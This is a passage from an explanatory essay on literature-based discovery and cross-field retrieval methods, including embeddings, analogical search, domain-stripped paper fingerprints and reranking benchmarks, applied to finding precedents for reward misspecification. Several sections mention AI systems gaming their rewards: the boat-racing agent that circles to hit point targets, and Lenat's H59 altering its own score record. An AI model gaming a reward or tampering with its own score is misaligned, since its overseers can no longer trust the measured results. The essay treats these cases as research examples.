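Such results are hard to interpret because the researchers knew what they were looking for. *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery* (Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye, 2017) describes an earlier replication in which the researchers deleted several highly ranked middle terms because they knew these did not lead to magnesium. Swanson had a different advantage. He had Raynaud's himself and often suffered from migraine, according to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on the field. He was not choosing blindly among the more than 300 million possible pairs of a disease and a substance in Medline's index.

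### From word counts to language models

Embeddings removed the need to list middle terms. In 1998 Michael Gordon and Susan Dumais tried an early form of embedding that could measure the similarity of two terms even if they never occurred together, but it had difficulty finding fish oil when starting from Raynaud's.

The best-known later example comes from materials science. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program called Word2Vec on 3.3 million abstracts, giving each of about 500,000 words a list of 200 numbers. They ranked materials by the cosine similarity between the list for each material's name and the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. To test the method, they repeated it using only the abstracts available up to a given year. On average, the top 50 materials were eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics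 within the next five years as a random material, and three times as likely as a material whose electronic structure already made it plausible. The test shows that the method predicted which materials researchers would study, but it did not measure whether those materials turned out to be useful.

*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* presents this as an update of Swanson's method rather than a new kind of discovery. Word2Vec's numbers approximately summarise how often each pair of words occurs close together compared with chance, which is nearly the quantity that Wren calculated. Two words that never occur together can still get similar numbers, but only if they occur near similar sets of other words. "Thermoelectric" and the name of an untested crystal can get similar numbers because materials scientists write about both in the same terms.

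Other systems record how two terms are connected. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "fish oil, treats, Raynaud's disease". Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, describe discovery in such a graph as predicting which triples are missing. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the company BenevolentAI used its knowledge graphs and other models to narrow 378 candidate drugs to six within two days. It selected baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) reports that a trial then found faster recovery and lower mortality, and that American regulators authorised emergency use in November 2020.

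*A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (Preiss, 2025) uses language models to read papers and judge the results, but it uses the ABC method to propose hypotheses, because earlier studies had found that models asked directly for new connections often returned familiar ones. The system gives a language model ten abstracts with examples of factual triples, and the model then extracts triples from new abstracts, using only the relations "treats", "affects", "augments", "produces" and "stimulates". The program removes 1,071 very common terms, such as "patient", and joins the remaining triples into chains. A language model then judges whether each proposed link is already established.

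Preiss compared these triples with those from SemRep, a widely used program that extracts triples by fixed rules. The language model's triples led to four known discoveries, including those involving fish oil and magnesium, and produced far fewer candidates to check than SemRep's. For Raynaud's and fish oil, the model found usable triples in 519 of 1,472 papers, compared with 430 for SemRep. In a later test on recent papers, the judging model classified 19% of the sampled links from the language model's triples as already known, compared with 28% of those from SemRep's.

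The replications were easier than an open search of all medicine, because Preiss used only papers that mentioned one of the two terms in each known discovery. The two extraction methods also produced different facts from the same papers, with fewer than 1% of their triples matching exactly. The judging model sometimes treated an indirect link as a direct one, for example between anticonvulsants and an eye disease caused by diabetes. Such an error could remove the kind of link the search is meant to find.

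The doubts about models' originality come from systems that are now old. Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, describes a later case in which Google's AI Co-Scientist proposed how genes spread among viruses that infect bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched one that a research group had already confirmed in experiments but not yet published. Elicit still judged in October 2025 that real discoveries from the field were rare.

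In an essay, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who all build such systems, count about 25 specific hypotheses from the leading groups and admit that few biomedical researchers use the tools. They also describe a trade-off between how surprising a hypothesis is and how likely it is to be true. For example, if one steroid helps COVID-19 patients, a similar steroid probably will too, but specialists don't need a program to suggest it.

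### Trying the method on reward misspecification

Suppose an alignment researcher in 2016 wanted to know what other fields had learned about reward misspecification. Using the ABC method with "reward hacking", a common name for the resulting behaviour, as A, the researcher would have found one useful chain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned Goodhart's law, as did economists writing about monetary policy, so the shared name links the two fields. However, the AI paper included the name only because its authors already knew of the connection. A search a few years earlier might have found no such term.

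The chain to Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model is weaker. Both literatures use "agent" and "task", but these are as common in their fields as "blood" is in medicine, so a sensible filter would remove them. They also mean different things in the two fields, since an economist's agent is usually a person.

For Kerr's insurance company, the chain breaks altogether. Compare it with OpenAI's boat-racing agent:

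- The agent hits targets, hitting targets adds points, and points determine its reward.
- The clerk overpays claims, overpaying prevents complaints, and complaints determine the clerk's rating.

In each case, someone rewards a measure, and the behaviour that improves it does not serve the measure's purpose. The ABC method looks for a B term that appears in both literatures, but boats and insurance claims have none in common. Only the relations within each case are alike. Embeddings of individual words are of limited help, because "targets" and "claims" rarely occur in similar sentences.

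The two cases also support different kinds of conclusions. Raynaud's patients have viscous blood and fish oil makes blood less viscous, so there is reason to expect that fish oil will help them. The insurance case has no causal link to the boat-racing agent, but it is useful because Kerr's diagnosis may also apply to the agent. Establishing whether it does requires the kind of mapping between problems that Jung and colleagues defined.

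Medicine also has the advantage of standard vocabularies, which record when different names refer to the same thing. Kastrin and colleagues give these vocabularies and Medline's free availability as the main reasons literature-based discovery has stayed mostly within biomedicine. Preiss suggests that about ten annotated abstracts would be enough to adapt the hybrid system to another field, but did not test this. Even with better extraction, the program would have no shared term for the boat and the insurance company. An alignment thesaurus could list "entanglement" beside "polysemanticity", but its compilers would first have to discover that the two ideas were related.

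The filter for established knowledge would need to change too. Preiss's judging model discards links that are already known, but a precedent is by definition known to somebody. The filter should instead check whether researchers in one field know something that those in the other do not.

Swanson's work on neglected papers fits the search for precedents better. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) had listed a hidden refutation of a hypothesis as one form of undiscovered public knowledge, and an old paper showing that a proposed remedy fails would be a valuable find for alignment researchers. Swanson looked for pairs of topics that only a few papers had connected, then for those papers that had rarely been cited. Of 846 random pairs of a disease and a substance, 789 had no papers connecting them. The search found 14 neglected articles,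 8 from the random pairs and 6 from searches involving migraine or magnesium, which Swanson had added as a known case. He became too ill to finish the study, so it does not show how many of the 14 deserved more attention.

An alignment researcher could use the same approach to look for rarely cited papers that mention both "reward hacking" and "incentive contract". This can recover a connection that someone has made and others have ignored. If nobody has written about the two problems together, the researcher has to match descriptions of them that do not depend on either field's terms.

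## Describing a problem without its field's vocabulary

To connect the boat-racing agent with the insurance clerk, a search must compare descriptions of what happens in each case. Researchers have tried two main ways to write these descriptions. The older one divides a paper into its purpose (the problem it addresses) and its mechanism (how it solves that problem). The newer one has a language model restate the whole paper in neutral terms.

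### Matching on purpose

NASA engineers needed to pack large solar panels into a small space and found a solution in origami, which folds a large sheet into a small shape. Spacecraft and origami serve a similar purpose here through different mechanisms, so a search by purpose rather than mechanism might find the connection.

Zhou, Zhou and Xu (2018) built an early search engine of this kind for about 2,000 abstracts, which crowdworkers had divided into background, purpose, method and findings. One version took the 50 papers closest in purpose to a given paper and ranked those with the most different methods first. But the collection might contain fewer than ten papers with a truly similar purpose, so looking for variety among the 50 could favour irrelevant papers. It was also unclear what it meant for one method to be "farther" than another.

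*Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine* (Kang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 1.7 million papers. One neural network marked the words in each abstract that described the paper's purpose or mechanism. A second turned the purpose into an embedding of 512 numbers, and the search engine compared a user's query only with these embeddings. The engine did not need to search for unusual mechanisms, because papers with similar purposes already used very different ones.

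Kang and colleagues recruited eight graduate researchers in science and engineering, but the library had too few papers for two of them. The other six each received 45 papers related to their own research problems, 30 from the purpose search and 15 from a keyword search. Only one paper appeared in both sets of results. The papers were in random order, and the researchers did not know which search had found each one. They thought aloud as they read, and two of the study's authors classified any resulting ideas.

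| Result of reading a paper | Purpose search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| New idea that needed substantial adaptation | 53 (32%) | 10 (12%) |
| New idea that the researcher could apply more directly | 3 (2%) | 16 (19%) |
| Either kind of idea | 56 (34%) | 26 (31%) |

The purpose search's advantage is less than threefold by percentage. The counts of 53 and 10 make it look fivefold because the researchers saw twice as many papers from that search. The two searches produced ideas at almost the same rate, as the last row shows. The purpose search mainly changed the kind of idea, from applying a familiar technique to adapting an unfamiliar one. For example, a researcher who wanted to move heat through semiconductors read about the metal fins that cool ordinary electronics, and thought of building microscopic fins that would turn the heat into mechanical energy.

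The purpose search had one advantage in the comparison. Members of the research team had removed obviously irrelevant papers from its results, about a quarter of those they looked at, while the keyword list was the unfiltered top 15 results. A later version with a better neural network found papers with partly matching purposes about as often without this filtering, but Kang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of ideas. They also did not follow up on whether any of the ideas worked.

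In a further set of case studies, six researchers wrote their own queries, 87% of which were noun phrases that did not express a purpose. One researcher, who studied how to simplify the work of nuclear power plant operators, searched for "task complexity". Changing the query to "scheduling tasks" led to algorithms that divide work among computers, and "assigning tasks" led to auctions in which operators might bid for jobs. The researcher said that papers from such distant fields would normally have seemed irrelevant, so a search tool may need to explain how a paper relates to the problem as well as find it.

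A language model can now write the search query. *Human-LLM Compound System for Scientific Ideation through Facet Recombination and Novelty Evaluation* (2024) describes a system that starts from one paper's purpose and mechanism and has a model invent analogous purpose-mechanism pairs within the same topic, in a neighbouring topic and in a different area of computer science. The model then turns each pair into a query of at most five words.

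For failure modes, however, purpose is the wrong thing to match. The insurance company wanted accurate payments and OpenAI wanted a boat to finish a race, so a search for similar purposes would not connect the two cases.

### Reducing a paper to what it computes

In *Same Problem, Different Field*, Kulikowski (2026) compares computations regardless of their purpose. The aim is practical, since researchers in one field often write their own program for a calculation that another field does with standard, well-tested software, because neither group knows the calculations are the same.

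A language model reads each paper once and writes a "fingerprint" of it. The main part is the mechanism skeleton, a description of about 100 words. The model is told to describe the objects the paper works on, the quantity it estimates or optimises, and the mathematical structure of the procedure, but it must not name the field or any well-known method. If the paper uses a named method, the model describes the mathematics instead. For example, PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages, becomes "the stationary distribution of a damped random walk on a weighted graph". This is the share of time someone would spend at each point of a network if they followed links at random and occasionally jumped elsewhere. The same description could fit a paper that ranks sports teams.

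Another example is a medical paper in the collection that estimates how a drug's behaviour varies from patient to patient. Its skeleton describes an unknown distribution of hidden parameters across "entities", each of which yields some noisy observations. It doesn't mention patients, drugs or doses. Astronomers and machine-learning researchers solve the same mathematical problem with other data.

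The model also gives each paper seven short labels, which Kulikowski calls facets.

| Facet | What it records |
|---|---|
| Structure | The general pattern of computation, based on a published list of 13 patterns |
| Data object | The main thing the method works on, such as a matrix, a graph or a sequence |
| Inference | How the method handles uncertainty |
| Problem form | The abstract goal, such as prediction, search or control |
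| Distribution | The statistical distributions that the paper measures and assumes |
| Complexity | Any guarantee that the paper states about the computation |
| Domain | The field, in broad terms |

The search then has two stages. The first compares the text of the fingerprints and keeps the 1,000 most similar pairs of papers from different fields. It uses TF-IDF, a form of keyword search that gives rare words more weight than common ones. The second stage checks four of the facets (structure, data object, inference and problem form) and keeps the pairs that agree on at least *k* of them:

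{ (*q*, *p*) in *C* such that Σ agree_*f*(*q*, *p*) ≥ *k* }

Here *C* is the set of 1,000 pairs, and agree_*f* is 1 if papers *q* and *p* have the same label for facet *f* and 0 otherwise. A missing label counts as 0. Suppose two papers both work on matrices and aim at estimation, but differ in structure and inference. The sum is 2, so the pair is kept if *k* is 2 but not if *k* is 3.

### What the rewriting achieves

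Kulikowski tested the method on 109 papers from 18 families. Each family contains papers from several fields that use the same mathematical method, along with some papers from those fields that use other mathematics. The papers form 5,812 pairs in which the two papers come from different fields, and 210 of these pairs are "twins", which solve the same underlying problem. The table gives each search method's average precision when it ranks all the pairs in one list. A random order would score about 0.04.

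| Search method | Abstracts | Skeletons | Whole fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (keyword search) | 0.222 | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-Embedding (general-purpose) | 0.226 | 0.439 | 0.462 |
| SPECTER2 (trained on scientific papers) | 0.182 | 0.347 | 0.319 |
| SciNCL (trained on scientific papers) | 0.149 | 0.332 | 0.337 |
| SPECTER (trained on scientific papers) | 0.095 | 0.300 | 0.334 |

Replacing abstracts with skeletons more than doubled the score for keyword search. It helped every other method too, but keyword search still scored highest. Once a language model has described twins in the same neutral terms, they share many words, so counting shared words works well. Adding the facets raised the score only from 0.513 to 0.557, a difference small enough to be chance.

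The scores in the last three rows are low because SPECTER and its relatives learn from citations, and place a paper close to those it cites. Researchers mostly cite their own field, so this training teaches a model to recognise fields, whereas a search for precedents has to match papers across them. These models also did poorly in larger tests. Jung and colleagues used queries from 26 fields and found that SPECTER2 put the right paper in its first ten results 9% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. SPECTER also did worse than other embedding models in *Teaching Through Analogies*.

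The name "domain-stripped" suggests that removing a field's vocabulary makes the difference. To test this, Kulikowski had a second language model write two skeletons for each paper, one with the field's words and one without them.

| Search method | Abstract | Skeleton with the field's words | Skeleton without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.222 | 0.314 | 0.352 |
| SPECTER | 0.095 | 0.151 | 0.255 |

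With keyword search, most of the gain came from describing the computation. Removing the field's words added only 0.038, which could be chance. Removing them mattered more with SPECTER, presumably because the model is sensitive to any clue to the field. Deleting the jargon from an abstract is therefore unlikely to help much on its own. The description also has to set out the parts of the problem and how they interact. *Teaching Through Analogies* supports this with a test on 400 scientific analogies, in which adding a list of a system's parts to the query raised the average hit rate of seven embedding models from 0.557 to 0.673.

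A more capable language model did not write better fingerprints. Kulikowski used Haiku, the cheapest of Anthropic's hosted models, and compared it with Opus, a much stronger one. They scored about the same on the 109 papers. On a larger collection, a search that combined text and facets scored 0.330 with Haiku's fingerprints and 0.159 with Opus's. Opus made finer distinctions, so papers that belonged together got different labels. But Kulikowski had defined the families broadly, and Opus's finer labels might score better on a benchmark with narrower families.

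The most surprising matches were between distant fields. The best match for a political science paper on inferring politicians' positions from their votes was a paper on recommending products to customers. Both problems involve finding a few hidden dimensions in a large, mostly empty table of preferences. Shared method names do not explain such matches, since by Kulikowski's count 93% of the skeletons contained none of the method names the model had been told to avoid.

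The skeletons might still have reflected each paper's field in less obvious ways. To check, Kulikowski chose ten papers and had another of Anthropic's models rewrite each one twice. One rewrite, the "re-skin", moved the paper to a different field but kept the computation, and the other, the "math-edit", changed the computation but kept the field and topic. A good fingerprint should change little after the re-skin and a lot after the math-edit. The fingerprints' average similarity to the original was 0.72 after the re-skin and 0.46 after the math-edit, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for abstracts. Eight of the ten papers fitted the expected pattern. This is good evidence that the fingerprints reflect the computation, although ten papers is a small sample and models from the same company may write similarly.

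The facets are more useful as a filter. The next table shows what happens to the 1,000 most similar pairs as the search requires more agreement. The number of pairs left can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Facets that must agree | Pairs left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.183 | 0.871 |
| At least 1 of 4 | 845 | 0.207 | 0.833 |
| At least 2 of 4 | 516 | 0.275 | 0.676 |
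| At least 3 of 4 | 160 | 0.531 | 0.405 |
| All 4 | 33 | 0.939 | 0.148 |

At the strictest setting, 31 of the 33 remaining pairs are twins, but the search misses the other 179 twins. This setting might suit a librarian who wants a short list of reliable suggestions. Someone looking for precedents cares more about recall and would do better to require one matching facet or none.

### A trial on unlabelled papers

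The benchmark contains only methods that Kulikowski already knew were shared by several fields, but a real search has to work when nobody knows whether a match exists. For a more realistic trial, Kulikowski added 392 other papers, including some with no mathematics, and excluded every pair in which both papers came from the benchmark. Kulikowski then used three language models to judge, from the abstracts of the highest-ranked pairs, whether one paper could use the other's method.

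A majority of the judges rated 3 of the top 5 pairs and 8 of the top 30 as genuine, but none of 30 random pairs. All eight were in the top 20, so the last ten added none. The judges seem reasonably reliable, since they accepted 20 of 23 known twins without being told which they were.

Some of the eight matches are less impressive than the total suggests. The first is between two papers on spacecraft motion and orientation, whose authors could probably have found each other by ordinary means. Another, which Kulikowski calls borderline, is between two studies that compare models for forecasting stock prices. A more distant match links a model of competing strategies in finance to research on why people reward cooperation, but one of the three judges rejected it.

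Only Anthropic models checked the 30 pairs, and they saw only abstracts. An Anthropic model had also written the fingerprints. Kulikowski tested four other matches by implementing them. In the most convincing one, about sixty lines of standard code replaced a specialised program for calculating drug doses. On that program's example data, the new code's estimate of how fast the body clears the drug was within 2.5% of the original. But Kulikowski had already traced this connection through citations and put it in the benchmark on purpose. The result shows that a match can be useful, but not how often the search would find one that nobody expected.

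In the trial, the top 1,000 of 82,786 pairs contained 62% of the known twins, compared with 23% when the search used abstracts. Neither reranking nor the facet filter can recover the remaining 38%. The benchmark is also small, with 92 queries. Jung and colleagues, whose own test has 1,300, attribute the small size of such collections to the labor of finding matches by hand.

### From computations to failures

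The main difficulty with using Kulikowski's fingerprints to find precedents is that they describe computations. If the language model finds no computational structure in a paper, the search skips it. The search would probably miss Kerr's article on rewards, Campbell's on indicators and Bainbridge's on automation, since all three make their case in words. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would get a skeleton because it is mathematical, but the skeleton might describe someone maximising a quantity over several activities, which would match many papers in which nothing goes wrong. The skeleton of a paper on the boat-racing agent would describe how the agent learns and might omit the circling.

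A search for failures would need a different instruction. It might ask the model to state who acts, what they can change, what determines their reward, what result someone else wanted, and which of these relations makes things go wrong. None of the studies described here has tested such an instruction, so the following example is only an illustration. An alignment researcher might describe reward misspecification like this:

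*A reinforcement learning agent trained on a misspecified reward function learns a policy that earns a high proxy reward but fails to achieve the designer's true objective.*

A domain-stripped description of the same failure might be:

*One party wants a result that it can only partly observe. It pays a second party according to something it can measure. The second party puts its effort into whatever raises the measure and neglects the rest, so the measure improves while the result gets worse.*

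The table shows where searching for the alignment terms would probably lead, and the terms used instead in incentive theory, the branch of economics that studies such arrangements.

| Alignment term | Where it leads | Neutral wording | Incentive theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning agent | Machine learning | The second party | Agent |
| Designer | Engineering | The first party | Principal |
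| Reward function | Machine learning | Pays according to something it can measure | Contract, payment |
| Proxy reward | Machine learning | The measure | Observed outcome |
| Policy | Machine learning or government | Where the effort goes | Effort on each task |
| True objective | Machine learning | A result it can only partly observe | Tasks that a contract cannot cover |

Suppose an economics abstract contains the sentence "Paying for a task that the employer can measure draws effort away from other tasks." Ignoring very common words, the neutral description shares "pay", "measure" and "effort" with that sentence, while the alignment description shares nothing. The neutral words also fit *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), in which an employer sees only the outcome of a salesperson's effort. In that paper, even the contract that maximises the employer's expected payoff can give the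 salesperson a reason to hide or cancel orders. The paper is too recent to be a precedent for the basic problem, but its references could lead to older work.

However, the match depends on luck, because the researcher has rewritten only the query. An economist who wrote about "distortion" and "non-contractible actions", as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do when they discuss the multitask model, might use few of the query's neutral words. Kulikowski avoids this problem by also rewriting every paper in the library. This takes a moderate amount of computation, since the model handled about a dozen papers at a time and needed roughly forty calls for all 501. A library of millions would need far more calls, and a search for failures would also need more than abstracts, which often leave out what went wrong.

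### Borrowing the other field's words

The alternative is to rewrite the query in the vocabulary of the field that might hold the answer. Jung and colleagues tried this with HyDE, which has a language model write imaginary passages that answer the query and then searches for papers resembling them. With eight such passages, keyword search put the right paper in its first ten results for 44% of queries, up from 16%.

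One of their queries was how to capture the relationships between stress at work and job satisfaction without including unnecessary connections. The right answer was a statistics paper on choosing which links to keep in a network of variables. Keyword search ranked it 148th of 151 because the query and the paper had almost no words in common. Five of the eight imaginary passages mentioned Gaussian graphical models, the type of network in the paper's title, and using the passages in the search moved the paper to first place. Jung and colleagues point out that the language model had supplied the connection itself. The technique therefore works best when the model already associates the problem with the right field, and it would help least with a precedent that everyone has overlooked, including the people whose writing the model was trained on.

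Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, removed some of this dependence by choosing the fields in advance. They had a language model restate each of 30 machine-learning problems in the vocabulary of other areas, such as robotics, speech and computer vision. For every problem, searching with these restatements found material from all seven areas covered, compared with an average of five with the original wording. But the results were less relevant, scoring 1.73 on a five-point scale instead of 2.16.

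They then had a model use the results to invent new methods. A judging model rated these methods more novel in 47% of head-to-head comparisons, and rated methods based on randomly chosen material more novel in 53%. With only 30 problems, this is effectively a tie. The test concerned new ideas, which may benefit from almost any unfamiliar material, whereas a precedent has to match the problem. Even so, a random selection is a useful baseline for any tool meant to find connections between fields.

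An alignment researcher could reasonably describe a problem both in another field's vocabulary and in neutral terms. If economics seems likely to have studied the problem, a query about principals, contracts and effort is more direct. A neutral description is more useful for fields that nobody has thought to search, if it is specific enough. For example, "something produces an unwanted effect" is too vague because it would fit almost any paper about a problem.

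A neutral description must keep the details that determine the remedy. In the example above, the second party neglects whatever the measure leaves out. Lenat's H59 instead wrote itself into the record that determined its score, so a description of that case has to state that the second party can alter the record. A vaguer phrase such as "the measure becomes unreliable" would cover both cases, and a search based on it would mix papers on how strongly to reward a measure with papers on how to protect a record from tampering.

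## Why the right paper is found but ranked too low

Even a neutral description matches every text in the library that shares its words, and those texts can rank above the right paper. Psychologists measured a similar weakness in human memory decades before anyone searched with modern embeddings.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour. The students had earlier memorised three stories, including one about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force but not a small group, so the general sent small groups down many roads at once.

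Gick and Holyoak told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved the problem. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 solved it. Two of those 3 gave partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well. In another of the experiments, 8% of students found the solution without any story.

The hint narrowed the search from everything the students knew to three stories, without identifying the right one or explaining the connection, and nearly all of the students then saw the match. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise this line of research with similar figures. About 10% of people find the solution with no story, about 30% with the story alone, and roughly another 50% after a hint. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people make such connections without prompting much less often when the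 two cases come from different fields and look different.

*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) describes a computer model of this pattern, named for "many are called but few are chosen". The first stage uses little computation to compare the current case with everything in memory. It counts the terms in each description but ignores how they fit together, so it can't distinguish "a dog bites a man" from "a man bites a dog". The second stage compares the structure of the best candidates with that of the current case, following Gentner's theory that an analogy rests on shared relations. The model explains why people judge analogies well when both cases are in front of them, yet mostly remember cases that are similar on the surface.

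How people store an experience also affects which analogies they think of, as Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) explain in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*. Someone is more likely to think of an atom if they remember the solar system as small bodies circling a central one than if they remember it as bodies held together by gravity. Kulikowski's domain-stripped fingerprints store papers in roughly the first way.

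### Disguised mathematics problems

Embedding search followed by reranking has the same two stages as MAC/FAC. *Retrieved but not ranked* tests both stages on texts where wording and structure favor different matches. The first test uses 500 competition problems and a library of 117,088 items. For each problem, the library has easy, medium and hard disguises, which are rewrites that keep the mathematics but change the wording. It also has about three near-misses, which keep most of the wording but change the mathematics.

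One of the problems asks for which positive integers *n* the inequality

√(*x* − 1) + √(*x* − 2) + … + √(*x* − *n*) < *x*

holds for every real number *x* ≥ *n*. The version in easy disguise uses *m* instead of *n* and a summation sign. It came fourth, with a cosine similarity of 0.821. First place, at 0.860, went to a text identical to the original except that < had become >. This one character makes the problem trivial, because no *n* works: once *x* exceeds *n*², the sum is always smaller than *x*.

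The table shows how often the right version appeared near the top, using embeddings from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen.

| Embeddings | Disguise | In first place | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Easy | 12.2% | 89.8% | 97.6% |
| Gemini | Hard | 0.0% | 10.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | Easy | 8.6% | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen | Hard | 0.0% | 2.8% | 21.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the correct item is "nearly always" in the top ten, but this holds only for the easy disguise. Under the hard disguise, the right version was missing from the top ten for 45% of problems with Gemini and 79% with Qwen. These figures use strict scoring, which counts only the right version as a success. Lenient scores for the top ten are 99% to 100%, but lenient scoring also accepts a planted near-miss, such as the reversed inequality, even when the right version is absent.

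The zeros in the table, however, understate how often an equivalent problem came first. The hard test counts only the version in hard disguise as right, although the easy and medium versions are the same problem. The easy or medium version came first for 74 of the 500 problems with Gemini and 50 with Qwen, and either would have satisfied a person looking for an equivalent problem. For nearly all the other problems, a near-miss came first.

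An alignment query in a library of real papers will turn up near-misses, such as papers about rewards and policies that deal with some other problem, even though nobody planted them there.

### The same task with different objects

The study's second test used a library of 336 records of an agent doing chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with nothing disguised. It had 118 queries, such as "Place a remote control on the sofa", and six types of task. The table shows how often the first result was correct under three definitions of "correct". MiniLM is an older and much smaller embedding model.

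| What counts as right | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of task | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same type, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same type, different object and location | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

Most of the successes in the first row involved the same object as the query. When the object had to differ, the two stronger models did about as well as picking at random, and when the location had to differ too, all three did worse than random. That shortfall is small, since Qwen's 11.0% is 13 successes and chance would give about 17. The drop from the first row to the second is far too large to be luck. It also matters more to a search for precedents, because a paper about the same objects will usually come from the same field.

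The study then reordered each top ten by how similar the wording was. In mathematics, this made the ranking worse under the easy disguise and no better under the hard one, because the near-misses were designed to keep the original wording. In the household test, it helped considerably, because records of the same type of task often share verbs. On a subset of 40 queries, comparing only the verbs gave most of the benefit, while comparing only the nouns gave little.

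Papers from different fields are more like the household records, because nobody was trying to hide the resemblance. So shared words can still be useful once a neutral description has removed the misleading nouns. This fits Kulikowski's finding that keyword search worked best on rewritten papers.

### What a language model recovers

Three language models reranked the same top-ten lists. Their instructions were to ignore wording and choose the candidate that needed the same mathematical method, or followed the same procedure, as the query. The study measures their success as a share of the recoverable gap:

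(first-place rate after reranking − first-place rate before) / (top-ten rate − first-place rate before)

A score of 100% would mean that the model chose the right item whenever it was on the list. The ranges below cover the different sets of embeddings.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, easy disguise | About 20–35% | 10–12% | 58–63% |
| Mathematics, hard disguise | 41–44% | 11–18% | 5–7% |
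| Household, different object | 43–59% | 69–76% | 44–48% |

All three models improved every ranking, but which model did best varied by test. Haiku was the best under the easy disguise and the worst under the hard one, while GLM did poorly in mathematics but best on household tasks. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its score under the easy disguise but lowered it to 23–27% under the hard one. A developer therefore cannot choose a reranker for precedents based on its results on another kind of problem.

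The share of the gap closed can also hide a poor overall result. Under the hard disguise, Gemini as the reranker closed 44% of the gap on the list from Gemini's embeddings and 41% on the list from Qwen's. But Gemini's list contained the right version for 55.4% of problems and Qwen's for only 21.0%, so the right version ended up first for about 25% of problems with Gemini's list and 9% with Qwen's.

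Part of the improvement may come from memorized problems. Of the problems under the hard disguise, 57 came from famous competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. With Gemini as both embedder and reranker, the gain on these was 19.8 percentage points higher than on the rest. The other five combinations of reranker and embeddings showed smaller differences in the same direction, any of which could be chance. A Gemini model also wrote the disguised versions, which may have given Gemini an advantage.

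This suggests that a reranker may easily recognise a precedent like Goodhart's law, which appears in many of its training texts, but do worse with an obscure paper that describes the same failure, which is the kind of paper a researcher needs the tool to find.

### Are embeddings too short?

Another possible explanation for poor rankings is that a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers cannot represent enough distinctions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that there is such a limit. Suppose that for every possible group of *k* papers in a library of *n*, some query must put exactly that group at the top. Suppose also that each paper in the group must score at least 2γ higher than any paper outside it. Each group then needs its own query embedding, and these embeddings must lie at least 2γ apart. Only so many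 fit in a space of *d* dimensions, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers, so

*d* ≥ ln *C*(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible groups. Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1. For one right answer among 117,088 items, the formula gives 11.67 / 2.40 = 4.9, so five dimensions could be enough. The table gives the minimum for other cases.

| Papers in the library | 1 right paper | 10 right papers | 100 right papers | 1,000 right papers |
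|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 42 | 329 | 2,334 |
| 10 million | 7 | 61 | 521 | 4,257 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, so the limit affects searches that must return any combination of many papers. Few failure modes are likely to have more than a handful of known precedents. The formula gives only a minimum, and real models need more. But *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) showed that when a search must return *k* papers from a library of *n*, the number of dimensions needed for even the widest possible margin between right and wrong papers grows only in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*). Making the library a thousand times larger therefore adds relatively few dimensions.

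Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of people and questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has two right answers. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right answers in their first 100 results. On a version with only 46 profiles, Gemini 2.5 Pro read everything at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly. Keyword search was nearly perfect on the full test. But when the researchers replaced words in the small version with synonyms, keyword search's score fell by 89%, while the score for Qwen's embeddings fell by 39%.

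Weller and colleagues blamed the number of dimensions for the failure. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, replied that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT if the right answers only have to outscore the wrong ones by any margin. They attributed much of the failure to unfamiliar material, since few ordinary documents are long lists of unrelated likes. Further training on similar examples raised their model's recall in the first ten results from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had also tried this but got no higher than 2.8%, so it is still unclear how much training helps.

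*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. For each query in 20 collections, they used the known answers to calculate an embedding that would put the right documents first. On nearly all the collections, these embeddings found at least 95% of the right documents, while the embeddings that models produced rarely found more than 50%.

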